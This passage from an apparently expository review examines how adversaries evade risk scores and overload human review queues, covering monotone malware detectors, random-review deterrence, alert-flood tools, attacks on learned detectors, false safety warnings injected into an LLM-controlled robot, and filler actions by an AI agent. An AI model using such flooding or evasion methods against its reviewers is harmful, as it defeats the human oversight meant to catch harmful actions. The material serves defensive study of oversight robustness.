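Gimenez and colleagues restricted a random forest to 40 hand-picked features that an attacker without the malware's source code would find hard to change, such as the number of functions that a program imports. Its AUC fell from 96.2% to 94.6%, but the share of programs that remained detected through all eight attacks rose from 81% to 98.5%. An automatic method, which kept only the features that none of the example attacks had lowered, had an AUC of 95.2% and no successful evasions. The automatic method needs a good supply of example attacks, while the manual method needs an expert who knows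 what attackers can do.

### Scores that additions cannot lower

Some evasions leave every warning sign in place and add something reassuring. Suppose the model in the worked example also had a feature d, such as an email address at a respected company, with a weight of −2. Adding d to the adversary's case would lower its log-odds from 1.5 to −0.5 and its score from 0.82 to 0.38, below the threshold of 0.4.

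In a monotone model, increasing a feature can raise the score or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. A logistic model is monotone if it has no negative weights. Gimenez and colleagues prove that an adversary cannot lower a monotone model's score if its features are monotone too, meaning that nothing the adversary can do lowers any of them. They also prove that, conversely, any model that fully resists a given set of changes is equivalent to a monotone model on suitably transformed features.

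The condition on features matters in practice. Monotone trees trained on a standard set of several thousand features still detected only 73.5% of the malicious programs under attack, fewer than the ordinary random forest did. Some of those features are proportions, such as how often each character appears in a program's readable text, and an attacker can lower these by adding more of something else. With the 40 hand-picked features, the monotone trees resisted every attack, but their AUC dropped from 92.7% to 76.2%.

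In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) ran the largest comparison, using 224,965 Android apps from Google's app store. Their adversary had full knowledge of each detector and could add up to 100 pieces of harmless code to a malicious app. It evaded the four ordinary detectors in the table at least 96% of the time but never evaded their monotone counterparts. The table shows how much the protection lowered F1, a measure that is high only if a detector finds most of the malware and raises few false alarms.

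| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5% | 23.6% | 23% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 37% |
| Neural network | 37.5% | 13.1% | 65% |
| New design (MalSets) | 48.1% | 38.4% | 20% |

Monotone models lose accuracy because they cannot count anything in a case's favour. If a harmless case differs from a harmful one only by having some reassuring feature, a monotone model that flags the harmful case must also flag the harmless one. MalSets loses less accuracy, partly because it records the strongest value that any single feature of an app produces on each of 200 internal scales, rather than adding up the evidence from all the features. Harmless code therefore cannot dilute a warning sign. Even with the loss, MalSets scored higher than ten of the twelve existing detectors in the study, most of which had no protection.

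The guarantee covers only additions. Malware authors can also remove the telltale features, which Herzog and colleagues describe as an open problem. Most of the evasions in the previous section worked by removing or replacing something. When a launderer makes smaller deposits, for example, a monotone score falls just as an ordinary one does.

Better features can deal with some replacements. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of a program that swaps one file-creation command for an equivalent one. The count of the first command falls and that of the second rises, but a feature that counts both together does not change. The researchers built a neural network that learns such combinations from example attacks. The share of programs that remained detected rose from 82% to 96%, and the AUC rose slightly. A bank could treat split deposits the same way, by scoring a customer's total over a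 month instead of each day's deposits.

### Setting the rule in anticipation

An organisation that can predict how people will respond to a rule can allow for the response when it sets the rule. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model this as a game with two moves. The organisation first commits to a rule f, which everyone can see. Each person then changes their features from x to whichever x′ gives them the most, which *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) writes as:

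**maximise γ × f(x′) − c(x, x′)**

Here γ is the value of a favourable decision. The organisation wants the rule that will be most accurate after everyone has responded.

Suppose a lender wants to approve applicants with a true credit score of at least 50, and any applicant would be willing to inflate their score by up to 10 points. A cutoff of 50 would approve everyone with a true score of at least 40. A cutoff of 60 would approve exactly the right people, because only those with a true score of at least 50 can reach it. But applicants between 50 and 59 would then have to inflate their scores to get a loan they already deserved, a drawback that *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) also points out.

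The equivalent for risk scores is to lower the threshold, which gives reviewers more work. In the worked example, lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.25 means an attacker no longer gains by disguising a case worth 8, but it also sends reviewers honest cases that have only feature a, or only b and c.

Hardt and colleagues showed that, for a natural class of cost functions, an organisation can get arbitrarily close to the best possible rule even if it learns only from labelled examples. In general, however, the problem is NP-hard, as *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, so no known method solves every case quickly. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) adds that when some groups can change their features more easily than others, a rule that treats everyone alike will make some unavoidable errors.

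The best evidence that anticipating manipulation works in practice comes from *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020). In a large field experiment in Kenya, rules that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to manipulate outperformed rules from standard machine learning. Some participants put effort into changing their behaviour in the wrong direction, which counts against the assumption that people respond perfectly, though professional criminals may well make fewer such mistakes. The difficulty of manipulation can also change once a rule is in force. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) cites evidence that lax oversight makes later manipulation easier.

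### Escalating when unsure

Many disguised cases end up only just below the threshold, because the adversary has no reason to make a larger change. A model can therefore abstain, giving no verdict, on any case too close to the threshold. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) tested this idea on small photographs that a model had to sort into ten categories. The adversary could alter each photograph slightly and succeeded if the model gave a wrong answer without abstaining.

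| Ordinary photographs on which the model abstained | Photographs on which an attack could succeed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50.9% |
| 30.1% | 29.2% |
| 47.7% | 11.7% |

When the model abstains on a case, a person has to review it. In the first section's example, a model that abstained on 30% of cases would send the reviewer about 3,000 cases a day instead of 209. The percentages for photographs won't carry over to payments, but abstentions will still add to the reviewer's load. An adversary might also cause abstentions to increase that load.

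If a system has only one score, abstaining just below the threshold is the same as lowering the threshold. An adversary who knows this can get below the lower threshold too, with a little more effort. Abstaining differs from lowering the threshold only when the model measures uncertainty in another way, such as by how far a case differs from its training data. Most of the models that Laidlaw and Feizi trained to abstain did so on nearly every image of random noise, although their training had included no such images.

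Reviewing uncertain cases can also improve the model. Herzog and colleagues simulated an analyst who each month labelled the 400 apps about which a detector was least confident. When disguised malware was among the candidates for labelling, training on the labels helped some detectors recognise it. The adversary's success rate fell from 97% to 20% against one ordinary detector and from 100% to 26% against another, but stayed at 100% against the oldest detector in the study. The simulation assumed that the analyst always gave the right label, but a tired analyst would make mistakes.

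### Reviewing at random

Every defence so far depends on the score, so an adversary who finds a way to lower the score escapes it. Random review can still catch that adversary, because an organisation that reviews a random share of the cases below the threshold is as likely to pick a perfectly disguised attack as an honest case. A 1% sample would catch very little directly, as the first section showed, so random review is more useful for deterring adversaries and measuring what the score misses.

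Let G be what the adversary gains if a harmful case passes and L what they lose if a reviewer catches it. Let p be the chance that a case gets a review and r the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful case. The adversary's expected profit is then (1 − p × r) × G − p × r × L. It is zero or less when:

**p × r ≥ G / (G + L)**

With G = 1 and L = 9, the right-hand side is 10%. If reviewers catch 80% of the harmful cases they see, p must be at least 12.5%.

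| Loss if caught | Required p × r | Required p if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 times the gain | 1% | 1.25% |
| 9 times the gain | 10% | 12.5% |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 62.5% |
| A quarter of the gain | 80% | 100% |
| Nothing | 100% | Impossible |

Random review therefore suits cases where getting caught has serious consequences, such as an employee losing a job or a customer facing prosecution. It cannot deter someone with little to lose. A thief who stands to gain $2,000 and risks only a stolen card worth $20 would be deterred only by a 99% chance of being caught. With r at 0.8, even reviewing every case would not deter the thief, although it would still stop most of the thefts.

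The other defences reduce the amount of random review needed, because disguising a case lowers the adversary's payoff whether or not the disguise works. If it lowers the payoff by c, the requirement becomes p × r ≥ (G − c) / (G + L). Suppose the adversary in the worked example has a case worth 8 and would lose 32 if caught. If evasion didn't lower the payoff, p would have to be 25%. Removing b and c lowers the payoff by 4, so a p of 12.5% is enough.

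Random review also works against splitting, because each piece is another chance to be caught. If p × r is 10%, reviewers have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 28 deposits, the number the shop owner made in the Australian case. This assumes that reviewers can recognise a single piece as suspicious, and they would need to see the account's history to do that.

These formulas assume that adversaries know the chance of review and weigh it sensibly. The organisation also needs to know r, which it can estimate by planting test cases. The extra reviews would also be a lot of work: in the first section's example, 9,791 cases a day fall below the threshold, and reviewing 12.5% of them would add about 1,220 reviews to a queue of 209. An organisation can avoid some of this work by reviewing large payments more often than small ones. An adversary can escape the higher rate only by accepting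 a smaller gain.

### Measuring what the score misses

Reviewers can estimate how many harmful cases fall below the threshold by checking a random sample from below it, since cases above the threshold don't provide this information. Suppose a share q of the cases below the threshold are harmful and reviewers catch every harmful case they see. The chance that n random reviews find none is then (1 − q)^n. If 300 reviews find none, the 95% upper bound on q is about 1%, because any higher share would make that result less than 5% likely. For other sample sizes in which reviewers find none, the bound is roughly 3/n. If reviewers catch only 80% of the harmful cases they see, the bound must be divided by 0.8, which raises 1% to 1.25%.

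A bound of 1% is almost useless when harm is rare. In the example, 1% of the cases below the threshold is about 98 a day, but there are only 10 harmful cases in total. It would take about 30,000 reviews to show that the true share is no more than one in 10,000, which is roughly the share before any attack. A small sample would also probably miss an evasion attack. If evasion raises the number of harmful cases below the threshold from one to six, 300 random reviews have only a 17% chance of including any of the six.

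An adversary can also weaken random review by submitting many harmless cases. Suppose the organisation has staff for 1,224 random reviews a day, enough for the 12.5% rate. If the adversary submits another 10,000 harmless cases a day that score below the threshold, the same reviews cover only 6.2% of the total. The chance of being caught falls from 10% to about 5%, and harmful cases become profitable again. The organisation could keep the rate at 12.5%, but only by reviewing 1,250 more cases a day.

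## How an adversary floods a review queue

### The alert-flood tools of 2001

Alert floods drew wide attention in March 2001, when the FBI warned about an unreleased program called Stick (Tedesco and Aickelin, *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, 2008). Stick set off huge numbers of false alarms in software that detects network intruders. Stick's author, Coretez Giovanni, wrote in *Fun with Packets* that the target was "the human processes that support intrusion detection". Giovanni argued that organisations hire just enough people to handle a normal load of alarms, so a large number of false ones leaves nobody free to find the real attack.

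Detectors at the time compared each packet, a small unit of network data, with a list of known attack patterns. The list for Snort, a popular free detector, was public. Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer (2003) describe how Stick and a similar tool, Snot, converted those patterns directly into matching traffic. These filler packets looked like attacks but did no harm. Their source addresses were random, so analysts had no single sender to block.

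In Giovanni's test, Stick caused more than 450 alarms in two seconds. An analyst working at 12 alerts an hour, the rate Erbacher assumed, would need more than 37 hours to clear them.

Tedesco and Aickelin list three possible effects of such a flood:

1. The detector's storage fills up, so it can't record anything more.
2. The detector cannot send out alerts fast enough, so it loses some of them or stops working.
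3. The analyst receives the alerts but can no longer tell real attacks from false ones.

The first two are equipment failures, which better hardware and software can prevent. In *Re: Stick DOS*, posted to a mailing list as Cortez (2001), Giovanni reported that one commercial detector had switched itself off during testing. Giovanni delayed the public release of Stick so that vendors could change their products. Tedesco and Aickelin point out that it is much harder to increase the human operator's capacity than to improve equipment, and they propose limiting the rate of alerts instead.

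The first effective fix made filler harder to produce. Two computers normally exchange a few packets to open a connection before they send data, but Snort had checked each packet on its own. From version 1.8, it could ignore packets that did not belong to an open connection. An attacker then had to send at least three packets for each alert and find a machine inside the network that would answer. The fix did not cover traffic that does not use connections.

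Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, built their own tool, which could imitate almost every pattern in Snort's list. They expected competent administrators to recognise a flood from Stick and soon find countermeasures. An organisation that recognises a flood learns that something is wrong, but not which of the alerts is real.

They were more worried about quieter uses of false alarms, such as what they call target conditioning. The attacker repeats one harmless pattern until an administrator has investigated it and learned to dismiss it, then uses the same pattern for a real attack. This takes far less filler than a flood because it does not have to use up the administrator's time. It can also have a lasting effect because, as *The Exclusion Ratchet* explains, security staff often respond to false alarms by adding a permanent exception to the detection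 rule. If the real attack fits the exception, it never reaches a reviewer.

Filler is easiest to make when the detection rules are public, but adversaries can also trigger detectors that learn from data. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) studies a website that uses one model to classify posts and a second to detect posts altered to fool the first. If the second model flags a post, a human moderator reviews it. The attack adds words that make the second model flag a post that the first still classifies correctly, so the moderator finds nothing wrong.

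In one test on film reviews, the share of posts that the second model flagged rose from about 8% to 78%. The detectors' accuracy fell by an average of 20 to 71 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the detector. The attacker could query both models and see their confidence scores, which a real website might not allow. Rusert expects moderators to lose time on these posts and lose trust in the detector.

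Adversaries can also cause false alerts by imitating an emergency. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, added short false safety warnings to the audio of a simulated household robot controlled by a language model. The warnings could make the robot stop. Some instructions that made the model less likely to stop led it to send false alerts to people instead, or to keep acknowledging the warnings without continuing its task. Two different warnings were at least twice as effective as the same warning repeated, apparently because the models treated them as independent evidence of danger.

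### What overload does to a case

Flooding a review queue can help an adversary in three ways. A harmful case may wait longer for review, it may lapse (never be reviewed), or a reviewer may approve it without examining it. Which of these helps the adversary depends on what happens to the case while it waits.

| What the system does with a waiting case | Delay | Lapse | Approval without examination |
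|---|---|---|---|
| Holds it until a reviewer decides | No gain | No gain | Harm passes |
| Holds it for a fixed time, then releases it | No gain until the time is up | Harm passes | Harm passes |
| Holds it for a fixed time, then rejects it | No gain | No gain | Harm passes |
| Lets it go ahead and reviews it afterwards | More time to do harm | Harm goes unnoticed | Harm goes unnoticed |

Intrusion alerts belong in the last row because the intruder is already active while the alert waits, so even a correct verdict may come too late. The hospital warnings in Geneva belong in the first row because the order waits for the prescriber's answer. A flood of such warnings helps a harmful order get through only if it changes the prescriber's decision. The same is true of repeated sign-in prompts, which an attacker with a stolen password sends until the user accepts one, and of the filler actions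 in Turan's simulation of an AI agent.

Holding every case until someone reviews it is less safe than it looks, because a flood delays legitimate cases too. A bank that holds thousands of customers' payments for hours will be under pressure to release some of them unchecked, which could let the adversary's payments through.

In some systems, a case can go unreviewed without entering a queue. Investigators at Worldline get a daily list of the 100 highest-scoring cards, so an adversary with 100 harmless cards that scored higher than a stolen one could keep the stolen card off the list. The investigators would have no more work than usual and would see no backlog that might reveal the attack. The adversary would have to obtain the 100 cards and make them look riskier than the stolen one, which might cost more than the stolen card is worth.

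The equation in the first section counts only harmful cases that reviewers approve. If a system releases cases after a fixed time or reviews them only after release, a case that nobody reviews has to count as approved.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose a reviewer can handle 60 cases an hour and normally receives 50. If an adversary adds 20 filler cases an hour, 70 cases arrive each hour and the backlog grows by 10. After eight hours the backlog is 80 cases, and a new case has to wait 80 minutes.

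In general, write λ for the normal number of escalations an hour, a for the number of fillers an hour and μ for the reviewer's capacity. If λ + a is greater than μ, then after T hours:

**backlog = (λ + a − μ) × T**

**wait for a new case = backlog / μ**

After the fillers stop, the reviewer can reduce the backlog by only 10 cases an hour, so it takes another eight hours to clear. A harmful case that arrives four hours after the last filler still has to wait 40 minutes.

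A flood can also delay reviews without exceeding the reviewer's capacity. Cases arrive irregularly, so a short queue forms whenever several come close together, and a busier reviewer takes longer to clear it. If cases arrive at random and each takes exactly one minute to review, queueing theory gives the long-run average wait as λ / (2μ(μ − λ)) hours, where λ now includes the filler.

| Fillers an hour | Total cases an hour | Average wait before review |
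|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2.5 minutes |
| 5 | 55 | 5.5 minutes |
| 8 | 58 | 14.5 minutes |
| 9 | 59 | 29.5 minutes |
| 10 or more | 60 or more | Grows without limit |

The first five fillers add 3 minutes to the average wait, while the ninth alone adds 15. An adversary therefore needs only a few fillers to cause long delays at an organisation that has cut staffing to just above the normal load.

An adversary needs fewer filler cases if it sends them all at once, although a sudden flood is easier to notice than a gradual one. Suppose the system releases any case that has waited four hours, and someone is reviewing round the clock. The adversary needs a backlog of 240 cases. At 20 fillers an hour, this takes 24 hours and 480 fillers, because the reviewer has enough spare capacity to clear half of them. If the adversary sends all the filler at once, 240 are enough.

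These calculations assume that the reviewer takes cases in order of arrival. If the reviewer starts with the highest risk scores, filler delays a harmful case only when the filler scores at least as high. Researchers have also used game theory to choose a review order that still works when the adversary anticipates it.

### A contest between filler and reserve staff

Organisations can respond to a flood by calling in more reviewers, so the outcome depends partly on whether the attacker or the organisation runs out of resources first. *Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) tested this in simulations based on a security centre at the US Army Research Lab. The centre was considering software that would decide every hour how many extra analysts to assign. The software had learned from random, simulated surges in alerts. Shah and colleagues replaced these with an attacker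 that learned, by trial and error, when to send extra alerts.

About 1,919 alerts arrived at the centre each hour, and its analysts could inspect 1,920. Managers kept the two numbers close because a larger gap would leave analysts idle. For surges, the centre had a reserve of 28,800 extra inspections every two weeks, equal to 15 hours of normal work, and could use up to 2,400 of them in an hour. The reserve came from managers, on-call staff, and time that analysts usually spent on reports and training. The centre considered it unacceptable for alerts to take more than four hours on average to deal with.

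The attacker knew the size of the backlog and how much of the reserve was left. The researchers ran each version of the contest 500 times.

| Attacker's extra alerts | Result |
|---|---|
| As many as the reserve, with a daily limit | Never above two hours |
| As many as the reserve, with no daily limit | Never above three hours |
| 10% more than the reserve, with a daily limit | Above four hours 22% of the time |
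| Sent in groups of 30, with a daily limit | Above four hours 12% of the time |
| Sent in groups of 30, after the software was retrained | Below two hours 95% of the time |

The attacker failed in the first two versions because each extra alert took only one extra inspection to clear. Shah and colleagues proved that, with high probability, a simple rule contains any attacker whose budget is no larger than the reserve. Whenever the backlog exceeds a chosen limit, the centre assigns just enough extra inspections to bring it back to that limit. The centre cannot run out of inspections before the attacker runs out of alerts. The proof assumes that analysts always work at the same speed.

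An attacker with enough alerts can exhaust the centre's reserve of extra inspections. In the third version, the software coped at first, but the backlog grew and stayed high once the reserve ran out. The researchers also considered an attacker who had 4,800 more alerts than the centre had extra inspections and sent 2,400 an hour from the start. They calculated that about 4,200 alerts would still be waiting after 14 hours, a delay of almost four hours, even if the centre had used its whole reserve.

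The attack with groups of 30 exploited a rule that the centre had to assign an extra analyst for at least 15 minutes, long enough to inspect 60 alerts. The software had learned only from surges in multiples of 60, never from smaller ones. A group of 30 could therefore make it use more inspections than there were extra alerts. If every group used up a full block of 60 inspections, only 14,400 alerts would exhaust the reserve, and the attacker could then use the rest of its budget.

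Shah and colleagues retrained the software on examples of this attack. It learned to let the backlog grow a little before assigning anyone, and the attack stopped working. Groups of fewer than 30 did not defeat it either. The simple rule had resisted the attack without any training, but a more aggressive rule, which cleared more of the backlog every time, ran out of reserve. A manager who calls in extra staff at the first sign of a surge may run out in the same way.

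The results depend heavily on the assumption that attacker and defender have similar budgets. An inspection takes an analyst's time, while generating an alert may take the attacker almost no effort. At the speed Giovanni reported, Stick would have produced 28,800 alerts in just over two minutes. The study therefore shows that clever timing gains the attacker little when filler is scarce, but an attacker with plenty of filler can flood the queue without it.

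The model also leaves out fatigue. Absences and equipment failures changed the analysts' speed, but having more alerts to inspect did not slow them down. The study measured how long alerts waited, not how many real attacks the analysts missed. Part of the reserve comes from the same people spending more of their shift on alerts, so a centre could meet its four-hour limit while its inspections got worse.

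### Feints mixed with real attacks

Huang and Zhu (2021) account for the effect of load on the reviewer in *RADAMS*. They studied the control room of an industrial plant, where an operator inspects alerts as they arrive. In what they call an informational denial-of-service attack, the attacker hides real attacks among feints, which are filler designed to look like attacks. For example, an attacker might repeatedly try to log in to a database with the wrong password while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The failed logins could trigger so many alerts that the operator does not respond to the temperature warning in time.

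The simulated operator can do one of four things with an alert: dismiss it as a feint, pass it to a senior analyst as a real attack, start inspecting it without reaching a verdict, or never look at it. The length of an inspection depends on the alert and on the operator's experience. The operator may abandon an inspection if a new alert seems more urgent. Each alert also has a maximum delay, after which a response would come too late to help.

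New alerts cause stress even if the operator doesn't switch to them. A little stress does no damage, but beyond a certain number of new alerts the operator becomes less efficient. Huang and Zhu based this on the Yerkes–Dodson law, a finding from psychology that performance is best at a moderate level of stress. Write ω(t) for the operator's efficiency at time t, from 0 to 1. The useful time spent on an inspection that lasts from t₁ to t₂ is then:

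**useful time = ∫ ω(t) dt, from t₁ to t₂**

At half efficiency, for example, an inspection that normally takes 20 seconds takes 40. More alerts arrive in that time, which reduces efficiency further.

The proposed defence, RADAMS, makes some alerts less noticeable, for instance by removing the sound or using a paler colour. Whenever the operator starts an inspection, it can play down the next few alerts so the operator has time to finish. It uses the operator's responses to learn how many to play down.

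The benefit is easiest to see in a simplified case that Huang and Zhu solve exactly. The operator drops everything for each new alert that is visible, and the software hides the next m alerts completely. Let β be the average number of alerts per second, d the number of seconds an inspection takes and p the chance that the operator reaches a verdict if given enough time. Then:

**P(operator reaches a verdict) = p × e^(−βd) × Σ (βd)ⁿ / n!, for n from 0 to m**

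If an alert arrives every 10 seconds on average and an inspection takes 20 seconds, βd is 2. With p equal to 1, the results are:

| Alerts hidden during each inspection | Chance of finishing the inspection |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 3 | 86% |

The rate of alerts and the length of an inspection appear in the formula only as a product, so an attacker who doubles the time each alert takes to inspect does as much damage as one who doubles the number of alerts. Organisations that count alerts would notice the extra alerts but might not notice the longer inspections.

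In the full simulation, new alerts arrived every 6 to 15 seconds on average, and real attacks took 15 to 20 seconds to inspect. Huang and Zhu measured risk in dollars, combining the costs of unfinished and uninspected alerts with the benefits of correct verdicts. For four categories of alert, RADAMS reduced this risk by 16% to 20%. The best strategy in every category was to play down the next three alerts, the most the simulation allowed.

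No human operators took part, so the reduction depends on the researchers' assumptions about attention. The benefit was about $200 if any interruption made the operator less efficient, but about $50 if the operator could tolerate two interruptions without slowing down. The dollar values are also estimates, based on analysts' salaries and the likely losses from attacks.

The strategy has its own risk, because some of the less noticeable alerts may be real. An attacker who knew that the software played down the next three alerts could send a feint and follow it immediately with the real attack. The operator could still return to the alert for the real attack later, but that might be too late in a plant where minutes matter.

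Huang and Zhu also assumed that a real attack costs 4 cents to launch and that the attacker has $270 for each 24-hour shift. When a feint cost a tenth as much as a real attack, a higher share of feints always increased the risk, and RADAMS made no difference once feints exceeded 80% of the total. At those prices, the attacker could afford about 24,000 attacks a day, 80% of them feints, or one attack every 3.6 seconds. An operator needs about 8 seconds to inspect a feint that looks critical, so even hiding the next three alerts would leave little time for anything else.

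When a feint cost half as much as a real attack, the most harmful mix was about half feints and half real attacks, because more feints would have used up money the attacker could have spent on real attacks. As with the Army centre, the defence worked best when filler was expensive. Measures that make filler more expensive, such as Snort's connection checks, may therefore help the operator more than a better alert display.

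### Steering cases to a chosen reviewer

In larger organisations, software may also decide which reviewer gets each case. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) studied systems that send each case to an AI model or one of several experts, whichever is likely to handle it best. They showed that small changes to a case can make the system choose the wrong one.

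An adversary might choose an expert who is bad at judging that kind of case. The researchers also mention overloading an expert with work, and a fraud in which the adversary steers cases to a partner who earns a fee for each one. Write r for the allocation model, j for the chosen expert and γ for the largest change that the adversary can make. The adversary's problem is then:

**minimise loss(r, x′, j) over all x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ γ**

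The loss is small when the allocation model strongly favours expert j. This resembles the evasion problem, except that the adversary tries to change who reviews the case instead of whether anyone does.

The main test used small photographs in 100 categories. Three simulated experts were each right 94% of the time in their own categories and usually wrong in the others. The third expert had only a few categories, and the adversary knew this. The table shows how often the whole system was right with ordinary training and with the researchers' method for resisting such attacks.

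| Attack | Ordinary training | Resistant training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Send to any wrong choice | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Send to expert 1 | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Send to expert 2 | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Send to expert 3, the weakest | 13.4% | 64.8% |

The changes affected only which expert judged each photograph. The experts judged the original photographs as well as before, so the whole fall from 72.8% to 13.4% came from choosing the wrong expert. Resistant training prevented most of the damage but lowered performance by about six percentage points when there was no attack. In a second test, on house prices, it prevented almost all of the damage with no measurable loss of performance.

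The experiments limited how far an attack could move an input from the original, but did not account for the money or effort an adversary would need to make the change. Each simulated expert also had unlimited time, so the experiments did not test what happens when an expert has too many cases.

An adversary who can steer cases to a chosen reviewer could cause a backlog with far fewer filler cases. Suppose ten reviewers each receive 50 cases an hour and can handle 60. If the software spreads filler evenly among them, the adversary needs more than 100 filler cases an hour to create a backlog. If the adversary can send all the filler to one reviewer, 11 an hour are enough. That raises the total number of escalations by only about 2%, which could easily pass for normal variation. For the attack to work, the harmful case must go to the same reviewer, and colleagues with spare time must be unable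 to take cases from that queue. Specialist reviewers are the most exposed, because few colleagues can do their work.

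## Why overloaded reviewers miss more

The queue calculations in the previous section mostly assume that reviewers judge a case equally well however many came before it. In practice, a reviewer with too many cases may also catch a smaller share of the harmful ones. People usually blame "fatigue", but the word covers at least four processes:

1. The reviewer has less time for each case, and so gathers less evidence about it.
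2. Harmful cases become rarer in the queue, so the reviewer wants stronger evidence before stopping one.
3. After a long watch, the reviewer becomes worse at telling harmful cases from harmless ones, even with enough time.
4. After many identical prompts, the reviewer stops looking at them and approves out of habit. Psychologists call this habituation.

A break should help a reviewer who has been on watch too long, but it does much less for one who approves more cases because nearly all of them are harmless.

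### Ability and reluctance

Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to distinguish harmful cases from their reluctance to call a case harmful. It needs two measurements. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful cases that the reviewer stops. The reviewer's own false alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless escalated cases that the reviewer stops. Sensitivity, d′, and the decision criterion, c, are then:

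**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

**c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))**

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of 0. A reviewer with a higher c is more reluctant to stop anything.

A reviewer who stops 93% of harmful cases and 7% of harmless ones has a sensitivity (d′) of about 3 and a criterion (c) of 0. Suppose the hit rate then falls to 78%. If the false alarm rate also falls, to 1.3%, d′ is still about 3 and only the criterion has changed. If the false alarm rate instead rises to 22%, c is still 0 and d′ has fallen by about half. Neither the hit rate alone nor the override rate, the usual measure in hospitals, can distinguish these two cases.

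Time pressure lowers d′. In a simple model where the reviewer collects independent pieces of evidence at a steady rate, d′ is proportional to the square root of the time spent. If d′ starts at 3 and c stays at 0, halving the time would reduce d′ to 2.1 and the hit rate from 93% to 86%.

Habituation is harder to recognise from these numbers. Suppose the same reviewer approves half of all cases without looking. The hit rate falls to 47% and the false alarm rate to about 3%, so the formulas give a d′ of about 1.7 and a c of about 1, as if the reviewer had become both less able and more reluctant to stop cases. Blatantly harmful cases can distinguish habituation from reluctance, because a reviewer who has only become more reluctant will still stop them, while one who isn't looking will approve half of them.

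### Why rare harm leads to more approvals

Write p for the share of escalated cases that are harmful. If wrongly approving a case and wrongly stopping one are equally costly, a reviewer makes the fewest mistakes by stopping a case only when:

**P(evidence if harmful) / P(evidence if harmless) ≥ (1 − p) / p**

When 10% of cases are harmful, the evidence must be at least 9 times as likely to come from a harmful case as from a harmless one. When 0.1% are harmful, it must be 999 times as likely. In the standard version of the theory, where the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, the best criterion is c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′. For a reviewer with a d′ of 3, this gives:

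| Harmful share of the queue | Required ratio | Harmful cases stopped | Harmless cases stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 93% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 9 | 78% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 99 | 49% | 0.12% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 21% | 0.007% |

The reviewer is equally skilled and equally rested in every row. A flood can therefore lead the reviewer to approve more harmful cases without tiring them. In the first section's example, the reviewer receives 9 harmful cases and about 200 harmless ones. With a d′ of 3, the best policy would stop about six of the nine. If an adversary added 1,800 filler cases that looked like the other harmless ones, the best policy would stop between three and four. Filler that looked more like the harmful cases would also reduce d′.

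It is unusual to assume that both mistakes are equally bad, since approving a harmful case is normally worse. If it is 50 times as bad, the required ratio is 50 times lower. At a harmful share of 0.1%, the reviewer should then stop 69% of harmful cases instead of 21%. A flood would still help the adversary, because the same reviewer would stop 98% if a tenth of the queue were harmful. People may also give too little weight to how bad each mistake is. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, higher rewards for finding rare targets improved detection, but rarity had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted.

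### The rare-target effect

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner brought the problem to wide attention with *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). In these experiments, people search displays for a target, such as a letter T among Ls or a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and say whether it is there. The researchers vary how many displays contain a target. According to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, making targets rarer can by itself raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30–40% or more.

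Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where targets appeared in 40% to 60% of displays with one where they appeared in 1% to 30%, usually 2% to 5%. When targets were rare, people's criterion was higher by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Sensitivity differed by 0.13 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero. The true shift in criterion may be smaller than 1.8, because small studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

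Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this effect. The meta-analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and US airport screeners also missed targets more often when they were rare. The effect is also hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce it, including making people work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare ones, but people also raised more false alarms.

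In the meta-analysis, the criterion moved much further when people got feedback after every display on whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was no target, which teaches people to expect none. In some tasks, such as spotting road hazards, the effect appeared only with feedback. Without feedback, people who classify one item at a time can even shift the other way, accepting more borderline items as targets when real targets become rare.

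A flood's success may therefore depend on whether reviewers find out that the filler was harmless. A security analyst who investigates a filler alert and finds nothing learns this right away, but a user who approves an AI agent's action may never learn whether it was safe.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. They recorded how often the minds of 60 people wandered during searches in which either 10% or 50% of displays had a target. If they are right, much of what looks like a change of criterion is a lapse of attention, like that of the reviewer who approves half of all cases without looking. Measures that keep reviewers engaged would then help more than the calculation above suggests.

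### Long watches

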